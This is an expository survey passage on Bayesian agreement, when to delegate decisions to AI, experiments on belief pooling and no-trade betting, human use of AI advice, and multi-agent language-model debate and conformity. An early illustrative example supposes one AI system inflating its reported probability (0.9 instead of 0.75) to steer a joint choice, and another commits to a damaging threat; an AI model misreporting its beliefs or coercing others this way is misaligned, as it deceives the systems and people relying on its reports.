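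For example, two systems must each adopt technical standard A or B. If both adopt A, welfare is 4 if E is true and 0 otherwise. If both adopt B, welfare is 4 if E is false and 0 otherwise. If they adopt different standards, welfare is 0. System 1 gives E a probability of 3/4, so it expects 3 from a joint choice of A and 1 from a joint choice of B. System 2 gives E a probability of 1/4 and expects the reverse. If each assumes that the other shares its prior, system 1 adopts A and system 2 adopts B, so welfare is 0. If only one of them had switched to the other's standard, that system would have expected welfare of 1 by its own prior.

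Even if the systems know each other's priors, they can still disagree about what to do, like two friends who want to spend the evening together but prefer different films. When priors differ, a shared goal no longer guarantees honest reports. If the systems agree to act on the average of their reported probabilities, system 1 can report 0.9 instead of 0.75. This raises the average to 0.575, so both adopt A, which system 1 believes is better for everyone.

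Mistakes about another agent's beliefs can be more dangerous when the designers have different ultimate goals and have adopted the welfare function as a compromise. Suppose one system demands resources from another and threatens to cause damage if it refuses. The target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 from the damage, so it gives in only if it believes the threat is binding with probability above 0.2. The threatening system assumes that the target will put this probability at 0.5, and commits itself to the threat. The target puts it at 0.1 and refuses, so the threatening system carries out the threat, although both would have preferred to avoid the damage. If they had known that they shared a prior, the threatening system could have foreseen the refusal and not committed itself.

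Designers could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance how their systems will calculate probabilities from data that both have observed, at least for high-stakes encounters. If they could coordinate on everything, they might build one system instead. The problem is most pressing for designers who can agree on goals but not on the details of how their systems form beliefs.

### When to delegate despite disagreement

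A person may disagree with an AI system and still have good reason to let it decide. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) analyse this choice from the person's point of view in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. Whether she should let the system decide depends on how she expects its opinions to vary with the facts, and she does not need to share its prior.

Start with the case where the two share a payoff. The person totally trusts the system if, for every quantity X and every number t,

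E_person[X | E_AI(X) ≥ t] ≥ t.

Total trust requires that once a person learns that the system's estimate of X is t or higher, her own estimate must be t or higher too. Herrmann and colleagues cite a theorem, proved by Dorst and colleagues in 2021, that a person should be willing to hand over every possible decision to an agent if and only if she totally trusts that agent.

The person who gives E a probability of 1/4 does not totally trust the system that gives it 3/4. She already knows the system's probability and thinks it would have been 3/4 whether or not E was true. It therefore leaves her own probability at 1/4, and she should not delegate the project decision to the system.

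Total trust weakens an older principle called reflection, which requires a person to adopt an expert's probability once she learns it. Herrmann and colleagues credit the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger with the result that, under standard conditions, a person reflects an expert exactly when she is willing to delegate to them. Total trust does not require her to adopt the expert's number. In one of their examples, the person considers two states, a and b, equally likely. The AI system assigns probability 0.8 to a when a is true, and 0.9 to b when b is true. If she must bet 1 on one of the states at even odds, she expects to gain nothing by choosing the state herself. The system would always choose correctly, so she expects to gain 1 by delegating.

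Yet if she learned that the system's probability for a was 0.8, she would be certain of a. They can differ in this way only because the system is unsure what probability it has assigned. If it knew that it had assigned 0.8, and that it does so only in state a, it would also be certain of a.

Delegating only some decisions requires less. Suppose the person gives rain a probability of 1/2. She knows that the AI system will assign either 0.6 or 0.4, and she thinks it is badly underconfident, with rain certain if it assigns 0.6 and impossible if it assigns 0.4. Someone will offer a bet that wins 1 − x if it rains and loses x if it does not. At x = 0.5, she expects to gain nothing by choosing without its forecast but 0.25 by delegating, because she believes the system will accept the bet only when it is going to rain. At any other x, she expects delegating to be at least as good.

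She would still disagree with some of its choices. At x = 0.9, the system always refuses the bet, but she would accept if she learned that its probability was 0.6. She would therefore do better to hear the forecast and decide for herself, if she could, than to delegate. She also should not let the system decide whether to bet that its own forecast favours the true outcome. She is certain that it does, so she would risk 0.9 to win 0.1, but the system is only 60 per cent confident and would refuse.

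Herrmann and colleagues then allow the system's goals to differ from the person's. If the system is certain of its own beliefs and goals, she can hand over every decision in a rich enough set only if it shares every strict preference between two acts that she would have after learning those beliefs and goals.

Much larger differences in payoffs can be harmless for a single decision. Suppose the person again gives E a probability of 1/2, so proceeding with the project has an expected payoff of 0.5. The AI system will see evidence that moves the probability to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability, and she trusts those figures. If it shares her payoffs, it proceeds only at 0.9, and she expects 1.25 from delegating. A more cautious system that values success at 1 and failure at −2 would make the same choices, so she loses nothing by using it. If that system instead valued failure at −20, it would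 never proceed. She would then expect 0 from delegating, so she should decide for herself.

Delegation may also change which decisions arise, because an AI system may have options that a person lacks. Herrmann and colleagues call this its reach. Suppose the system that shares her payoffs needs access to the company's accounts, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this access will draw it into a negotiation with an expected loss of 100. Her expected payoff from delegating falls from 1.25 to

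(0.99 × 1.25) − (0.01 × 100) ≈ 0.24,

which is less than the 0.5 she expects from deciding alone. The system still makes better decisions about the project than she does, but she should not delegate on those terms.

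## Experiments with people: do they converge, and do they learn from AI advice?

In the models so far, people work out exactly what another agent's report or choice reveals about that agent's evidence. Laboratory experiments can test whether real people do this, because the experimenter can set up many of the conditions the agreement theorems require. She tells everyone the prior, gives out private signals by a known rule and explains the procedure to the whole group. She can then calculate the correct probability for each participant at each stage. If the participants still fail to converge, the cause is probably how they update or what they expect of each other, rather than different priors. But because the experimenter supplied the prior, the results cannot show whether people share one outside the laboratory.

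### Pooling information through a public number

*Public and Private Information* (McKelvey and Page, 1990) compared real people with perfect Bayesians who learn from a public statistic. Each person acts on private information, everyone sees a summary of the group's actions, and they all act again. Perfect Bayesians who repeat this process eventually pool all their information.

Suppose five people want to know which of two equally likely urns the experimenter is using. Each gets an independent signal that points to the right urn with probability 2/3. Four signals point to urn A and one to urn B, so four people give urn A a probability of 2/3 and one gives it 1/3. The experimenter announces only the average, 0.6.

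A perfect Bayesian can work out that only four signals for A and one for B would produce this average. The signal for B cancels one of the signals for A, and each of the remaining three doubles the odds. The odds on A are 8:1, so all five people should now report 8/9, or about 0.89. If they moved to the average instead, they would agree on 0.6 and miss most of what the group knew.

McKelvey and Page found that their theory roughly predicted people's behavior, but people drew inferences less efficiently than perfect Bayesians would and pooled only part of their information.

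Market prices can also serve as a public statistic. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, ran three series of experiments with traders who had different information. Rational expectations theory, which assumes that traders infer all they can from prices, predicted the same result in all three. Trading pooled the information efficiently in two of the series, one where all the traders had identical preferences and another where they could trade a complete set of securities, each of which paid out in only one state.

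Prices may have been easier to interpret in those two markets. When traders value the same asset differently, a high bid might reflect good news or just a stronger preference for the asset. When traders have identical preferences, a high bid is more likely to reflect good news.

### Bets that nobody should accept

The no-trade theorem rules out bets based only on private information, but seeing why a particular bet is bad can take several steps of reasoning. Suppose Ann and Ben are offered a bet on four equally likely states. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Ben learns whether it is 1, in {2, 3}, or 4. The bet takes place only if both accept.

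| State | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −6 |
| 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 |

If Ann considers only the average payoff in her cell, she always accepts, because she expects to gain 1 in {1, 2} and 0.5 in {3, 4}. Ben expects to gain 1 in {2, 3}, so he accepts there too. But Ben would refuse in state 1, where he is sure to lose 6. So when Ann knows that the state is 1 or 2, the bet can take place only in state 2, where she loses 4, and she should refuse. When Ben knows that the state is 2 or 3, he should foresee that Ann will refuse in state 2. The bet could then take place only in state 3, where he loses 2, so he should refuse as well. That leaves only state 4, where Ann loses 1, so she should refuse in {3, 4} too, and the bet never takes place.

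Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat studied betting games of this general kind in 2001. *No Trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2007) reports that this study and later ones found substantial betting, although theory predicts none.

Carrillo and Palfrey let people set the terms of the deal in their own experiment. They recruited 86 Princeton students and paired them for 20 paid rounds, with new partners and roles each time. The seller in each pair owned an asset, and each player privately received a random whole number from 0 to 100. Depending on the session, the asset was worth the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers. Everyone heard the rules together and had to pass a quiz on them before starting.

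In some sessions, the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it. In others, the seller submitted a price and the buyer submitted a bid at the same time, and they traded at the seller's price if the bid was at least that high.

Apart from trivial cases, rational players should never trade in this game. For any price, the highest-numbered seller who would offer it can expect to gain only if the asset would be worth less than the price when that seller meets the lowest-numbered buyer who would accept it. That buyer can expect to gain only if the asset would be worth more than the price in the same meeting, so they cannot both expect to gain. The argument holds whatever the players' attitudes to risk, so a taste for gambling cannot explain why people trade.

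| Value of the asset | Trading rule | Pairs that traded | Pairs that traded when the buyer's number was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the numbers | Seller's offer | 31.9% | 57.6% |
| Average of the numbers | Simultaneous bids | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| Lower number | Seller's offer | 24.2% | 32.8% |
| Lower number | Simultaneous bids | 16.7% | 32.1% |
| Higher number | Seller's offer | 30.8% | 53.6% |
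| Higher number | Simultaneous bids | 21.7% | 32.8% |

The published version, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *No trade*, gives an overall range of 19 to 35 per cent.

Sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions, and buyers gained what sellers lost. Suppose the asset is worth the average of the two numbers and the seller's number is 40. The buyer's number is 50 on average, so the seller might value the asset at 45, ask for 60 and expect to gain 15. A buyer who estimates the asset's value from their own number alone will accept 60 only if that number is above 70. Such buyers have an average number of about 85, so the asset is worth about 62.5 and the seller loses about 2.5 on a typical sale.

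This seller has made the error that Eyster and Rabin (2005) describe in *Cursed Equilibrium*. In their model, players correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' information. The seller knows how often buyers accept 60 but overlooks that they do so when the asset is worth more. A price of 60 is best for a seller who ignores this connection completely. A price of 70 would have been safe, because the average of 40 and another number up to 100 is at most 70.

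Carrillo and Palfrey compared their data with this extreme form of the model, which has no adjustable parameters. In the sessions where sellers named a price, it misclassified 12.5 to 20 per cent of the buyers' decisions, about as many as the best straight-line rule fitted to the data. It predicted trade in 21 to 29 per cent of pairs, and the observed rate was 24 to 32 per cent.

The model's predictions were less accurate for sellers. It predicted that sellers would lose money only when the asset was worth the higher number, but they lost money in all three of these versions. It also predicted no trade when the seller's number was higher, but 11 to 15 per cent of such pairs traded.

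The timing of decisions also mattered, although the two trading rules are equivalent in theory. When buyers saw the seller's price before deciding, they were less cautious and more pairs traded, even though the price gave buyers a clue to the seller's number.

People had plenty of chances to learn, since they played both roles and saw the other player's number after every round. Trade became less common in the last ten rounds in four versions of the game but more common in the other two. Carrillo and Palfrey tested whether buyers or sellers had changed how they used their numbers. Only 3 of the 12 tests were significant at the 5 per cent level, and in one of those the change reduced buyers' profits.

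Failing to think about the other side's information is therefore a good explanation for much of the trade, but not all of it. In *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues discuss games in which the players' combined payoff from betting is negative. People often bet in these games even when a loss-averse person reasoning only one step ahead would refuse.

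### How much people learn from another person's estimate

Betting gives people opposing interests, so they have good reason to be suspicious of each other. Experiments on advice remove that conflict. A person gives an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the fraction of the distance that the person moves:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

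Someone who changes their estimate from 40 to 46 after hearing another person's estimate of 60 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. If both people had equally good, independent evidence and little else to go on, the right weight would be 0.5.

In experiments published in 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people usually give more weight to their own first estimate than to an adviser's, a pattern they called egocentric discounting. People can know the reasons for their own opinion better than the reasons for someone else's, but that does not make their own opinion more accurate.

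Georg Weizsäcker found a similar reluctance in 2010, when he reanalysed 13 experiments on social learning. In these experiments, people receive a private signal and see what others chose before making their own choice. To be right as often as possible, they should go against their own signal whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right (odds above 1:1). The average participant did so only when the odds were above 2:1. Someone with that threshold would still follow a signal that had a 60 per cent chance of being wrong (odds of 1.5:1), and would be right 40 per cent of the time instead of 60.

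Both tendencies slow the conversations described earlier. A person who underestimates what another's choice reveals will rule out too few states, so the next speaker can learn less from that person's reply.

### Advice from an AI system

In an early test with professionals, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI system's predictions. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues note in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) that access to the predictions made diagnoses worse in some cases, because the radiologists combined the AI's information with their own imperfectly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen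 themselves.

In a 2025 experiment on online fact-checking, Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky also found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated their own accuracy and only partly because they underestimated the AI's. People put in less effort when the AI was confident. So advice can have too little influence on a person's estimate and still reduce the evidence the person contributes.

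In other experiments, people relied on AI too much. Amin and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and co-authors in which making an AI system more accurate could increase this reliance enough to worsen the team's results. Explaining the AI's decisions did not appear to reduce the reliance, and in some studies it increased it. But AI advice improved performance in other experiments on medical imaging and image classification, and in a large trial in call centres.

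How much weight a person should give to an AI's estimate depends on how accurate it is and how much of its evidence the person already has, so these results do not support a single correction such as always trusting AI more. An experimenter who knows only how accurate the person and the AI are cannot tell whether someone who barely changed their estimate was stubborn or had recognised evidence they had already counted.

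### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70 per cent of patients who have it and 1 per cent of those who do not. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5 per cent. If the doctor and the AI system use independent evidence, a second flag raises it to 83.1 per cent.

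Now suppose the AI system has learned to read the scan the same way as the doctor, so it flags exactly the same patients. Its flag adds no information, and the probability stays at 6.5 per cent. But a doctor who thinks the flags are independent will conclude that it is 83.1 per cent. If she starts treatment whenever she puts the probability above one half, she will treat every patient she flags, instead of waiting for further tests as she would have done without the AI system. More than nine in ten of those patients will be healthy.

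Overlap is usually partial, so the AI system's advice combines new information with information the doctor already has. Amin and colleagues modeled this case in February 2026. In their model, a person and an AI system each observe some of a common pool of cues about an unknown quantity, and each reports the average of the cues they observed. The cues are equally reliable and have independent errors. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI system's cues that the person has already seen.

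The model measures the quality of evidence by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI system's. The person knows all three but thinks that the AI system's cues are independent of her own. She weights each source by its precision, and the average squared error of her final estimate is

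1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is the error she would have if the evidence really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap.

Suppose each cue has a precision of 1, and the prior is worth two cues. The doctor has 18 cues. The AI system has five, four of which are among the doctor's, so λ = 0.8. Deciding alone, the doctor has an average squared error of 1/(2 + 18) = 0.0500. With the AI system's estimate, T is 25 and her error becomes

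1/25 + (2 × 0.8 × 5)/25² = 0.0528.

The AI system's estimate is informative, but it makes her own estimate about 6 per cent worse. She gives a weight of 1/25 to each of her own cues and to each of the AI system's, so the four shared cues get 2/25 each and their errors have too much influence. The one new cue does not add enough information to make up for this. She also becomes more confident, because she wrongly thinks her squared error has fallen to 0.0400.

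A perfect Bayesian who knew about the overlap but saw only the two averages would have an error of 0.0494. Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into the benefit of the new information and the harm from misusing it. In this example, the new information reduces the error by 0.0006 and misusing it increases the error by 0.0034, so the advice increases the error overall.

The perfect Bayesian would give the AI system's estimate a weight of about 6 per cent, but the doctor gives it 20 per cent. Discounting advice can therefore help someone who neglects correlation. If the doctor treated the AI system's estimate as half as precise as it is, her error would be 0.0499, slightly lower than if she decided alone. The radiologists' two mistakes may have partly cancelled out in the same way. If so, persuading people to trust an AI system more could make them less accurate unless they also learned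 to recognise overlapping evidence.

More accurate advice can also overcome the problem. Amin and colleagues prove that when more than half of the AI system's cues are redundant, advice helps a person who neglects correlation only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1).

If at most half of the AI system's cues are redundant, its advice always helps. In the doctor's case, the threshold is 20 × 0.6 = 12 cues. An AI system with 15 cues, 12 of them shared, would reduce her error to 0.0482. But if it had more than about 20 cues at the same overlap, its estimate alone would be more accurate than her combination of the two. Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually be better to bypass people who keep combining evidence this way. A perfect Bayesian would never face this problem, because she could always improve on the AI system's estimate by adding her own evidence correctly.

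The formula implies that double-counting can increase the person's squared error by at most 12.5 per cent compared with deciding alone. The rare disease example shows that the harm can be much greater when a decision depends on whether a probability crosses a threshold. Amin and colleagues model what happens if people neglect correlation completely, but they do not measure how often people do so. They leave to future work measuring the overlap in real tasks and modelling how people might learn about it with practice.

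They suggest training AI systems to predict what people miss. If the AI system in the example reported only its one new cue, the doctor would be right to treat it as independent. Her error would fall to 1/21, or about 0.0476, which is lower than with the system that gave her 15 cues, 12 of which she already had.

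## Experiments with language models: what their agreement and disagreement show

Two copies of the same language model seem to meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem better than any two people do. They have identical learned weights, which might serve as a common prior, and when they work together each usually receives the other's full answer. Yet copies often answer the same question differently. Konigsberg, in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, argues that the theorem does not apply to them because it is about beliefs and language models have none.

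### Samples or beliefs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The system picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Konigsberg argues that when a model produces the sentence "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%", it does so because the sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, not because the model has assigned rain a probability of 0.7. Two copies of a model with the same prompt have the same information, so only the random draws can make their answers differ.

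Konigsberg uses the term "pseudo-disagreement" for cases where two samples differ, or where two models turn the same input into different outputs. Genuine disagreement, in his terms, comes from different evidence about the world. He claims that pseudo-disagreement carries information about the models but none about the world.

He also doubts that language models meet the theorem's other premises. A model's weights, not its training data, correspond to a prior, so two models trained on the same text from different random starting points have different priors. Rewording a question can also change a model's answer, which would not happen if the model conditioned correctly.

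However, the theorem requires less than Konigsberg supposes. Its proof uses only a rule that assigns a number to each cell of an agent's information, and doesn't require the agent to have beliefs in a richer sense. Konigsberg considers the objection that models contain internal representations that track the truth, and replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. But a thermometer's reading is still evidence about the temperature, and someone whose two thermometers disagree should take both readings into account.

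The same is true of two different models. Suppose model 1 answers 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and model 2 answers 80 per cent correctly, with independent errors. A listener who starts with both answers equally likely raises the probability of "yes" to 0.6 when model 1 answers "yes", then lowers it to 3/11, or about 0.27, when model 2 answers "no". Konigsberg would call this pseudo-disagreement because both models received the same question, but model 2's answer has still changed the listener's probability for a fact about the world.

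His argument is stronger for repeated samples from one model. Someone who already knows that a model answers "yes" in 70 per cent of its runs learns nothing about the world from one more run.

Agents can also have private evidence if they have different documents or tools. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), three agents estimated the state of a machine. Each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70 per cent of the time, and all three saw the result of the same inspection. Suppose the inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 4:1, and all three readings indicate a fault. Each reading multiplies the odds by 7/3, so each agent should report odds of 28:3, a probability of about 0.90. Multiplying the three agents' odds would count the inspection three times and give about 813:1. Counting it once gives about 51:1, a probability of 0.98.

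Chu and Shen ran this task with two sizes of Alibaba's model Qwen3.5. For all 32 patterns of observations, they recovered the exact pooled probability with a formula that counts the inspection only once. The agents' reports worked as an ideal Bayesian's would in this task, whatever process produced them. The task used simple, known probabilities, so this result does not show that the models would be calibrated on questions about medicine or politics.

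### Groups whose members hold different facts

Private evidence helps a group only if its members exchange it. Li, Naito and Shirado tested this in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) with HiddenBench, a set of 65 group decisions. Every agent receives some shared facts, which favour a wrong option, and some private facts. Only the combined facts reveal the right option.

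In one task, four agents choose whether to shelter in North Hill, East Town or West City. All of them know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and only one other knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The other two agents know that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town and that a fire is blocking the truck, which together rule out the tunnel. North Hill, which initially looked unattractive, is therefore the right choice.

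Li and colleagues first tried three such tasks on groups of people and groups of GPT-4.1 agents.

| Group | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion | Correct when given every fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both groups, but it helped the agents less, even though they reasoned better when they had all the facts. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups of agents were 30.1 per cent accurate, while single agents with every fact were 80.7 per cent accurate. Larger groups did worse. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well its groups performed.

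The agents could use a private fact once someone had mentioned it, but they rarely looked for facts that nobody had mentioned. This is partly because Li and colleagues do not tell the agents that their information differs. The agreement theorems, by contrast, assume that each agent knows what the others might have seen. An agent that assumes everyone has the same facts has no reason to ask for more. It may also treat another agent's preference for West City as confirmation, even though that preference comes from facts it has already counted. Human groups have a similar weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups spent substantially more of their discussion on shared information than on what only one member knew.

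The low score doesn't measure how well agents work together in general. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. A simple, structured communication procedure also improved the results substantially. Newer models have replaced GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, one of the better performers, so the exact figures may be out of date.

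### What the messages leave out

A group can fail because its messages cannot carry the necessary information, because the sender leaves something out, or because the receiver misuses what it receives. Chu and Shen designed tasks that separate these causes.

The first example has the same structure as the two coins. One agent knows which of two equally likely types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the customer received. Exchanging their probabilities that the two types match tells neither agent anything new. In a larger version that also involved capacity and temperature, the best way of pooling the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave 60.

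Chu and Shen calculate how much information the probabilities lose:

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

H is entropy, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the outcome Y. S is the shared information, P is the agents' exact probabilities and U is their private evidence. For the connectors, the loss is one bit (about 0.69 nats, the unit Chu and Shen use), because the evidence determines the outcome but the reports leave two outcomes equally likely. In nine versions of another task, the actual penalty for the larger Qwen3.5 model was within 0.02 nats of the calculated loss. A perfect reasoner would have the same loss, so a better model cannot avoid it unless the agents send different information.

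The other two causes do depend on the model. In a second task, one agent has an error code and the other has a manual with 16 or 64 entries. When messages could total only 64 tokens, sending as many entries as would fit gave 74 correct answers out of 100. When the agent with the error code sent it before the other replied, both Qwen models got all 100 right. But a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, left the error code out in 32 of 50 exchanges, so having that agent write first did not help. With a manual of 1,024 entries, compactly encoded, the larger Qwen model received the whole manual but answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when Chu and Shen let it reason for longer.

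Shi and colleagues tested whether two agents would solve mazes better by exchanging probabilities instead of moves. Each agent saw a map with half the cells hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents took turns giving either a proposed next move or a probability for each move. Exchanging probabilities worked no better than exchanging moves for GPT-5 and two versions of GPT-5.4, and slightly better for GPT-4.1-mini.

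Shi and colleagues then trained a small program on 100 mazes with known solutions to correct the models' probabilities, as in the calibration protocols described earlier. After four rounds, each of the four models had an average success at least twice as high as with uncorrected probabilities. The models' stated probabilities therefore contained some information about the right move, which counts against Konigsberg's claim that such outputs reflect only the models.

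The correct move was "down" or "right" 97 per cent of the time, which is a simpler explanation for part of the improvement. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any prediction of "up" or "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the correction did slightly better than the rule.

Longer messages did not fix the problem either. GPT-5.4-nano agents solved almost no mazes when they sent each other full responses, including an explanation. The same model solved more than 85 per cent when it had the whole map.

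### Debates in which agents see each other's answers

In a multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and then revise their own. They usually start with the same information, so any benefit has to come from reasoning rather than pooling evidence. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates between five copies of a model with a majority vote on the copies' first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for debates in which every agent saw every answer.

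| Model | One agent | Vote without debate | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model. Each agent has points for every possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to that answer's points. After reading a round of answers, the agent adds one point to each answer for every agent that gave it.

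Suppose five agents each start with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each answers correctly with probability 0.6. Each agent then adds one point for each of the five answers given. On average, three of those answers will be right, which gives each agent 9 points out of 15 for the right answer and leaves the probability at 0.6. If four are right, the probability rises to 10/15, or about 0.67, and if only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or about 0.53.

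Each agent's probability of answering correctly is therefore a martingale. Debate can make the agents more alike, but it does not make them more accurate on average. Voting improves accuracy because it combines separate draws. In this example, a majority of the five first answers is right 68 per cent of the time, and with 101 agents this rises to about 98 per cent.

Aaronson's proof also used a martingale, but each message in it carried private evidence, so the agents' estimates became more accurate as they changed. In the model of Choi and colleagues, every answer is a random draw from the same opinion. An agent that knew this would learn nothing from the others' answers and would stay at 0.6.

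The result depends on the rule for adding points, which ignores the quality of the arguments, so real debates can go better or worse than the rule predicts. On arithmetic questions, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent was right 81 per cent of the time, and voting raised this to 99 per cent. After three rounds of debate, the group was right only 67 per cent of the time. Copying one agent at random would have kept accuracy at about 81 per cent, so the debate seems to have introduced errors. Both models in the table are small and several generations old. Choi and colleagues found that voting still accounted for most of the gains with a larger version of Qwen2.5, but today's strongest models could perform differently.

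Debate was much more successful in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which tested teams of mostly different models on logic puzzles. Every character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies or a spy who may do either, and the agents must work out who is who. By voting, the agents completely solved 17 per cent of the four-character puzzles before debate and 69 per cent after it. For eight-character puzzles, the share rose from 3 to 36 per cent.

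An agent can check an argument about a logic puzzle, so one valid argument can be better evidence than several votes. Aumann's agents would not need such a debate, because they already know everything that follows from what they know. But comparing results before and after debate cannot show how much of the gain came from exchanging arguments, because the agents also had more opportunity to reason as they went through the puzzle again one character at a time, and a stronger model could break ties.

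### Estimates that leave their starting range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that agents' probabilities often end up outside the range of the group's starting values, which couldn't happen if the agents only averaged each other's probabilities. Three copies of a model read the same symptoms, gave probabilities for possible diseases and revised them over five rounds, with each copy reading one neighbour's previous answer. With Llama-3.1-70B, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease rose more than 10 percentage points above the highest starting value in 77 per cent of runs. The figure was 23 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 27 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

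Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden "anchor", an internal opinion that keeps pulling on its estimate whatever its neighbour reports. When they fitted this anchor model to some runs and used it to predict others, it clearly beat averaging for Llama but not for Qwen, and it did worse than averaging for gpt-oss. They inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and caution that they have not found them inside the language models. All three language models are older ones.

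This finding is consistent with the martingale result. A martingale rules out a rise in the average over many runs, whereas Pokharel and Dantu recorded the highest point that any agent reached in each run. In the example with points, all five agents start at 0.6, and one lucky round takes them to 0.67, which is outside the starting range.

Leaving the range can also be rational, as it was for the ideal Bayesians with independent signals in the two-urn example. The agents diagnosing diseases had no independent signals. Their confidence may have risen because they reasoned further about the symptoms, or because they treated another copy's reading of the same symptoms as new evidence. Despite this rise in confidence, Llama's groups ended with the right diagnosis in 43 per cent of runs, compared with 57 per cent for each of the other two models.

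### Conformity and evidence

An agent conforms when it adopts an answer because others gave it, not because of their evidence or arguments. An experimenter can detect conformity by increasing the pressure to agree while leaving the evidence unchanged. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) did this by telling three agents how they related to one another. In one version, the prompt described each agent as responding positively or negatively to the others' opinions and proposals. The added text contained nothing about the question.

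One team combined Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mixtral-8x22B and answered 1,000 exam questions. The table covers the questions on which its members initially disagreed.

| Outcome | Negative relationships | Positive relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 33.8% | 76.9% |
| Consensus on the right answer | 22.6% | 44.9% |
| Consensus on a wrong answer | 11.2% | 32.0% |
| Share of consensuses that were right | 66.9% | 58.4% |

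Positive relationships doubled the rate of correct consensus but almost tripled the rate of wrong consensus. Some agents may have paid more attention to good arguments, but the increase in wrong answers suggests that many gave in. An observer who sees only that the team agreed should therefore be less confident in its answer if the prompt encouraged agreement.

Shen and colleagues also compared text describing positive relationships with no relationship text at all. Across two teams, two sets of factual questions and three kinds of relationship, the positive text lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons. Text describing every relationship as neutral lowered it in all 12. These teams, too, consisted of older models that have since been replaced.

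Stronger models may be better at resisting a wrong majority. In the logic puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that agents facing a wrong majority moved to the right answer in 34.4 per cent of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0 per cent with GPT-5-mini, but in only 3.6 per cent with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the majority was right, its members kept the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time.

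Agents can also express more or less agreement without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, ran debates on 50 political and social questions with more recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of their replies when the instructions were friendly, but in only 10 to 19 per cent when they were hostile. Yet in every group, agents' final answers matched their initial ones in more than 92 per cent of comparisons. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents should have changed their minds. Even so, comparing agents' answers before and after a debate is a better way to measure convergence than relying on how much agreement they express.

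### Why copies of one model are weak evidence

Consensus is strong evidence when the members of a group make their errors independently. Suppose five agents each answer 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right before anyone answers. If their errors are independent and all five say "yes", the odds that they are right are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

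Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE* that repeated samples come from closely related distributions, so agreement between them may reflect the model rather than the world. Konigsberg extends the point to different models trained on overlapping text.

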